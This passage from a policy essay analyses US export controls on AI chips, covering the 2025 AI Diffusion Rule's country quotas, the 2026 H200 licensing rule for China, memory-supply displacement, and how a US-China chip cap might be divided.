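Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, and data centres count together if their operators network them to work as one. A cloud company could presumably still serve Chinese customers from many small, unconnected sites, which would be adequate for running trained models but of little use for training a large one.

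Dividing the supply by country requires a rule for which country's share a chip counts against. It could be the country where the chip is located, where its owner is based, or where the developer renting it is based. If a Chinese developer rents a chip in Malaysia from an American company, these are three different countries.

### Quotas for 150 countries

The United States has twice written national chip quotas into its export rules. Neither rule capped production, but both show what officials would have to administer under a cap.

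The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule set who could import advanced chips, how many, and where they could install them (Harithas 2025, Center for Strategic and International Studies). The United States and 18 allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and about two dozen other places remained nearly shut out. Around 150 other countries could buy limited amounts.

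Each of these middle countries had an allocation of total processing performance. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials would presume approval of licence applications until exports to a country exceeded its allocation, and then refuse them. The allocation therefore worked as a queue by licence date within each country, which gave companies a reason to apply before they needed chips.

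Large cloud companies could avoid the country limits by getting a general authorisation. An authorised company from the United States or an allied country could place up to 25 percent of its computing power outside those countries, with no more than 7 percent in any one country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 250,000 in middle countries, including at most 70,000 in India.

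Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that each company would concentrate on three big markets, since 7 percent in each would use up 21 of the 25 percent allowed, and that small countries would get the remainder. It also objected that officials would choose a few companies, which would then use their closeness to the regulators to protect their position against newcomers. Those companies would also benefit as scarcity raised prices in the middle countries. In the running example's terms, the United States would have created a scarcity rent abroad and given it to American and allied cloud companies, and the treasury of the country hosting the chips would have received none of it.

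The bureau's counting method strengthens this objection. Chips that went to authorised companies did not count against a country's allocation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A local company without authorisation could therefore be stopped by its country's limit while an authorised American competitor kept building there.

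Counting sales to each country was also a problem. Before the rule came out, ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, warned that a seller could hardly know whether its next sale would take a country over the limit. The government would have to add up every company's sales, including those of foreign firms. The bureau responded with a public dashboard that listed each country's allocation and the processing performance licensed so far. This might have worked for licences, though a licensed order that never shipped could still have counted against the limit. A production cap would make the initial count easier, because inspectors could record chips at a handful of factories, but they would still have to track each chip to a country.

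The dashboard was never tested in practice. Companies had 120 days to comply, and in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the bureau formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. The predictions about favouritism are plausible, but no market data support or refute them.

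### Half of what Americans buy

The Trump administration's quota applies only to older chips sold to China. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a 2024 chip, to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the American government, as JD Supra reported. The rule followed on 15 January 2026.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to China. An exporter must show that its exports of a product have no more than 50 percent of the total processing performance of the units it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. It must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity from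 similar or better chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from each shipment.

The testing also brings chips made in Taiwan through American customs, where the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff. At the $27,000 that Chinese buyers were reportedly paying, the tariff would be $6,750 a chip. In this case, the country that controls the quota also collects revenue from it.

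Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many chips the 50 percent limit allows. IFP assumes that Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s and that three-quarters were in the United States, which gives China about 787,500. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, puts the limit at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, and McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, puts it at around a million H200s. The limit also rises by one chip for every two shipped to American buyers, so if it were holding back sales to China, Nvidia would have a reason to offer Americans a discount on old chips.

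A ratio like this doesn't necessarily waste much. If A and B shared a million chips and B got half as many as A, A would have 667,000 and B 333,000. The misallocation loss would be about $185 million, a ninth of the loss from an equal split, because the ratio happens to be close to the ratio of demand.

The critics mostly attack the certificates. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that an exporter can't credibly promise to leave American supply untouched when memory chips are so scarce, but that the Commerce Department would struggle to disprove such a promise. CNAS calls the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable and points out that the administration can change the rule or approve sales above the limit whenever it likes. McGuire also fears the precedent, because applying the same ratio to Nvidia's newer GB300 could allow China to buy 2.5 million of them.

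Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the sales by saying they would strengthen American technology companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, subtitled "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement", took the opposite view.

Beijing has held back sales more than the 50 percent limit has. Levi Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that in July 2026 Washington was licensing more buyers but deliveries remained negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, roughly a ninth of IFP's estimate of the limit.

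In November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments, without explaining why or for how long. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. The licensing policy still stands. On 2 December, Rhodium Group still described withdrawing H200 licences as a step Washington might take.

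Unused quotas complicate a cap. If China refused its share of American chips, for example, other governments would have to decide whether to let factories make those chips for someone else or leave them unmade.

### What an exported chip displaces

As with any national quota, the promise not to delay American orders raises the question of what the factories would have made instead. IFP tried to answer it for the H200.

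It found only weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock would take chips from Americans. Nvidia had about 700,000 of them in late 2025, when American companies mostly wanted newer models. But some might have bought H200s at the Chinese price, which was below the $30,000 to $34,000 charged online in America.

Making new H200s, by contrast, uses high-bandwidth memory that could go into Nvidia's newer B200s. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight of the same type, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. The B200 is so much faster that those 75,000 would have about 1.7 times the processing performance of the 100,000 H200s. IFP estimates that the United States loses more computing power than China gains.

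These figures are an upper limit because they assume that memory makers can't produce more of this memory, however much Nvidia offers. If larger orders led suppliers to make half of the extra stacks, 100,000 H200s would displace 37,500 B200s. IFP has good reasons to think that supply was close to fixed in 2026. All three memory makers had sold out their capacity, and in March Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its next generation of chips.

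Under a cap, the number of B200s displaced by H200s would depend on whether governments counted chips or computing power. The estimate implies that a B200 does about 2.3 times the work of an H200. If the cap limited the number of chips, every H200 for China would displace one B200 and provide less than half its computing power. If the cap limited computing power, 100,000 H200s would displace only about 44,000 B200s, and total computing power would stay the same. A cap on computing power would therefore make it easier for countries to divide old and new chips without arguing over who gets which.

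### What China would accept

Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), which he wrote with Simon Goldstein, concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade if it wants a deal that binds both sides.

The argument is a strong reason not to divide permits in proportion to current chip stocks. Suppose A has 3 million chips and B has 1 million, and a quarter of each original stock wears out each year, so that none is left after four years. If A gets 750,000 new chips a year and B gets 250,000, A will still have three times as many as B after four years, and after forty. If each gets 500,000 a year, they will both have 2 million after four years. The split matters far more under a cap than in a growing market, because the country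 that is behind has no other way to catch up in chips.

How much China could hold out for depends partly on what it expects to have without a deal. Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 give a rough idea of this. The table shows China's share of the two countries' combined computing power, calculated from Rhodium's ratios.

| American policy | China struggles to make more chips | China makes many more chips |
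|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from American clouds | 17 percent | 25 percent |
| Strict controls on chips, smuggling and remote access | 6 percent | 17 percent |

Salib's throttling would help by making the threat of tighter controls credible, which would reduce what China could expect to gain by refusing. But the threat works best if Chinese chipmaking goes badly, and Chinese leaders may expect it to go better than it does in Rhodium Group's weaker scenario. Tighter controls might also push China to build its own industry faster, as Jensen Huang and others have argued. The Chinese government has already left 600,000 American chips waiting in Hong Kong, so it may not be very worried about losing the next shipment, although it could still care about losing rented computing.

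The United States may find parity just as hard to accept. President Trump has said he wants to keep the American lead, and Rhodium Group describes a camp in Washington that would slow American AI only if controls slowed China as well. One compromise would start with a split close to each country's share of present stocks and move towards equal shares over ten years. China would get a date for catching up, and the United States would keep its lead during the years it thinks most dangerous. Each side would have to trust the other not to abandon the agreement when the schedule no longer favoured it.

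Paying China to accept fewer chips looks less promising. In the two-country example, B could take an equal share and sell half of it for $2.5 billion. It would then have a third as many chips as A, and Salib expects China to reject that position.

China might also insist on permits to make chips instead of permits to buy them from Nvidia. IFP estimates that a million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. If China received permits for 500,000 H200-equivalents that were valid only in Chinese factories, it could at first use about half of them.
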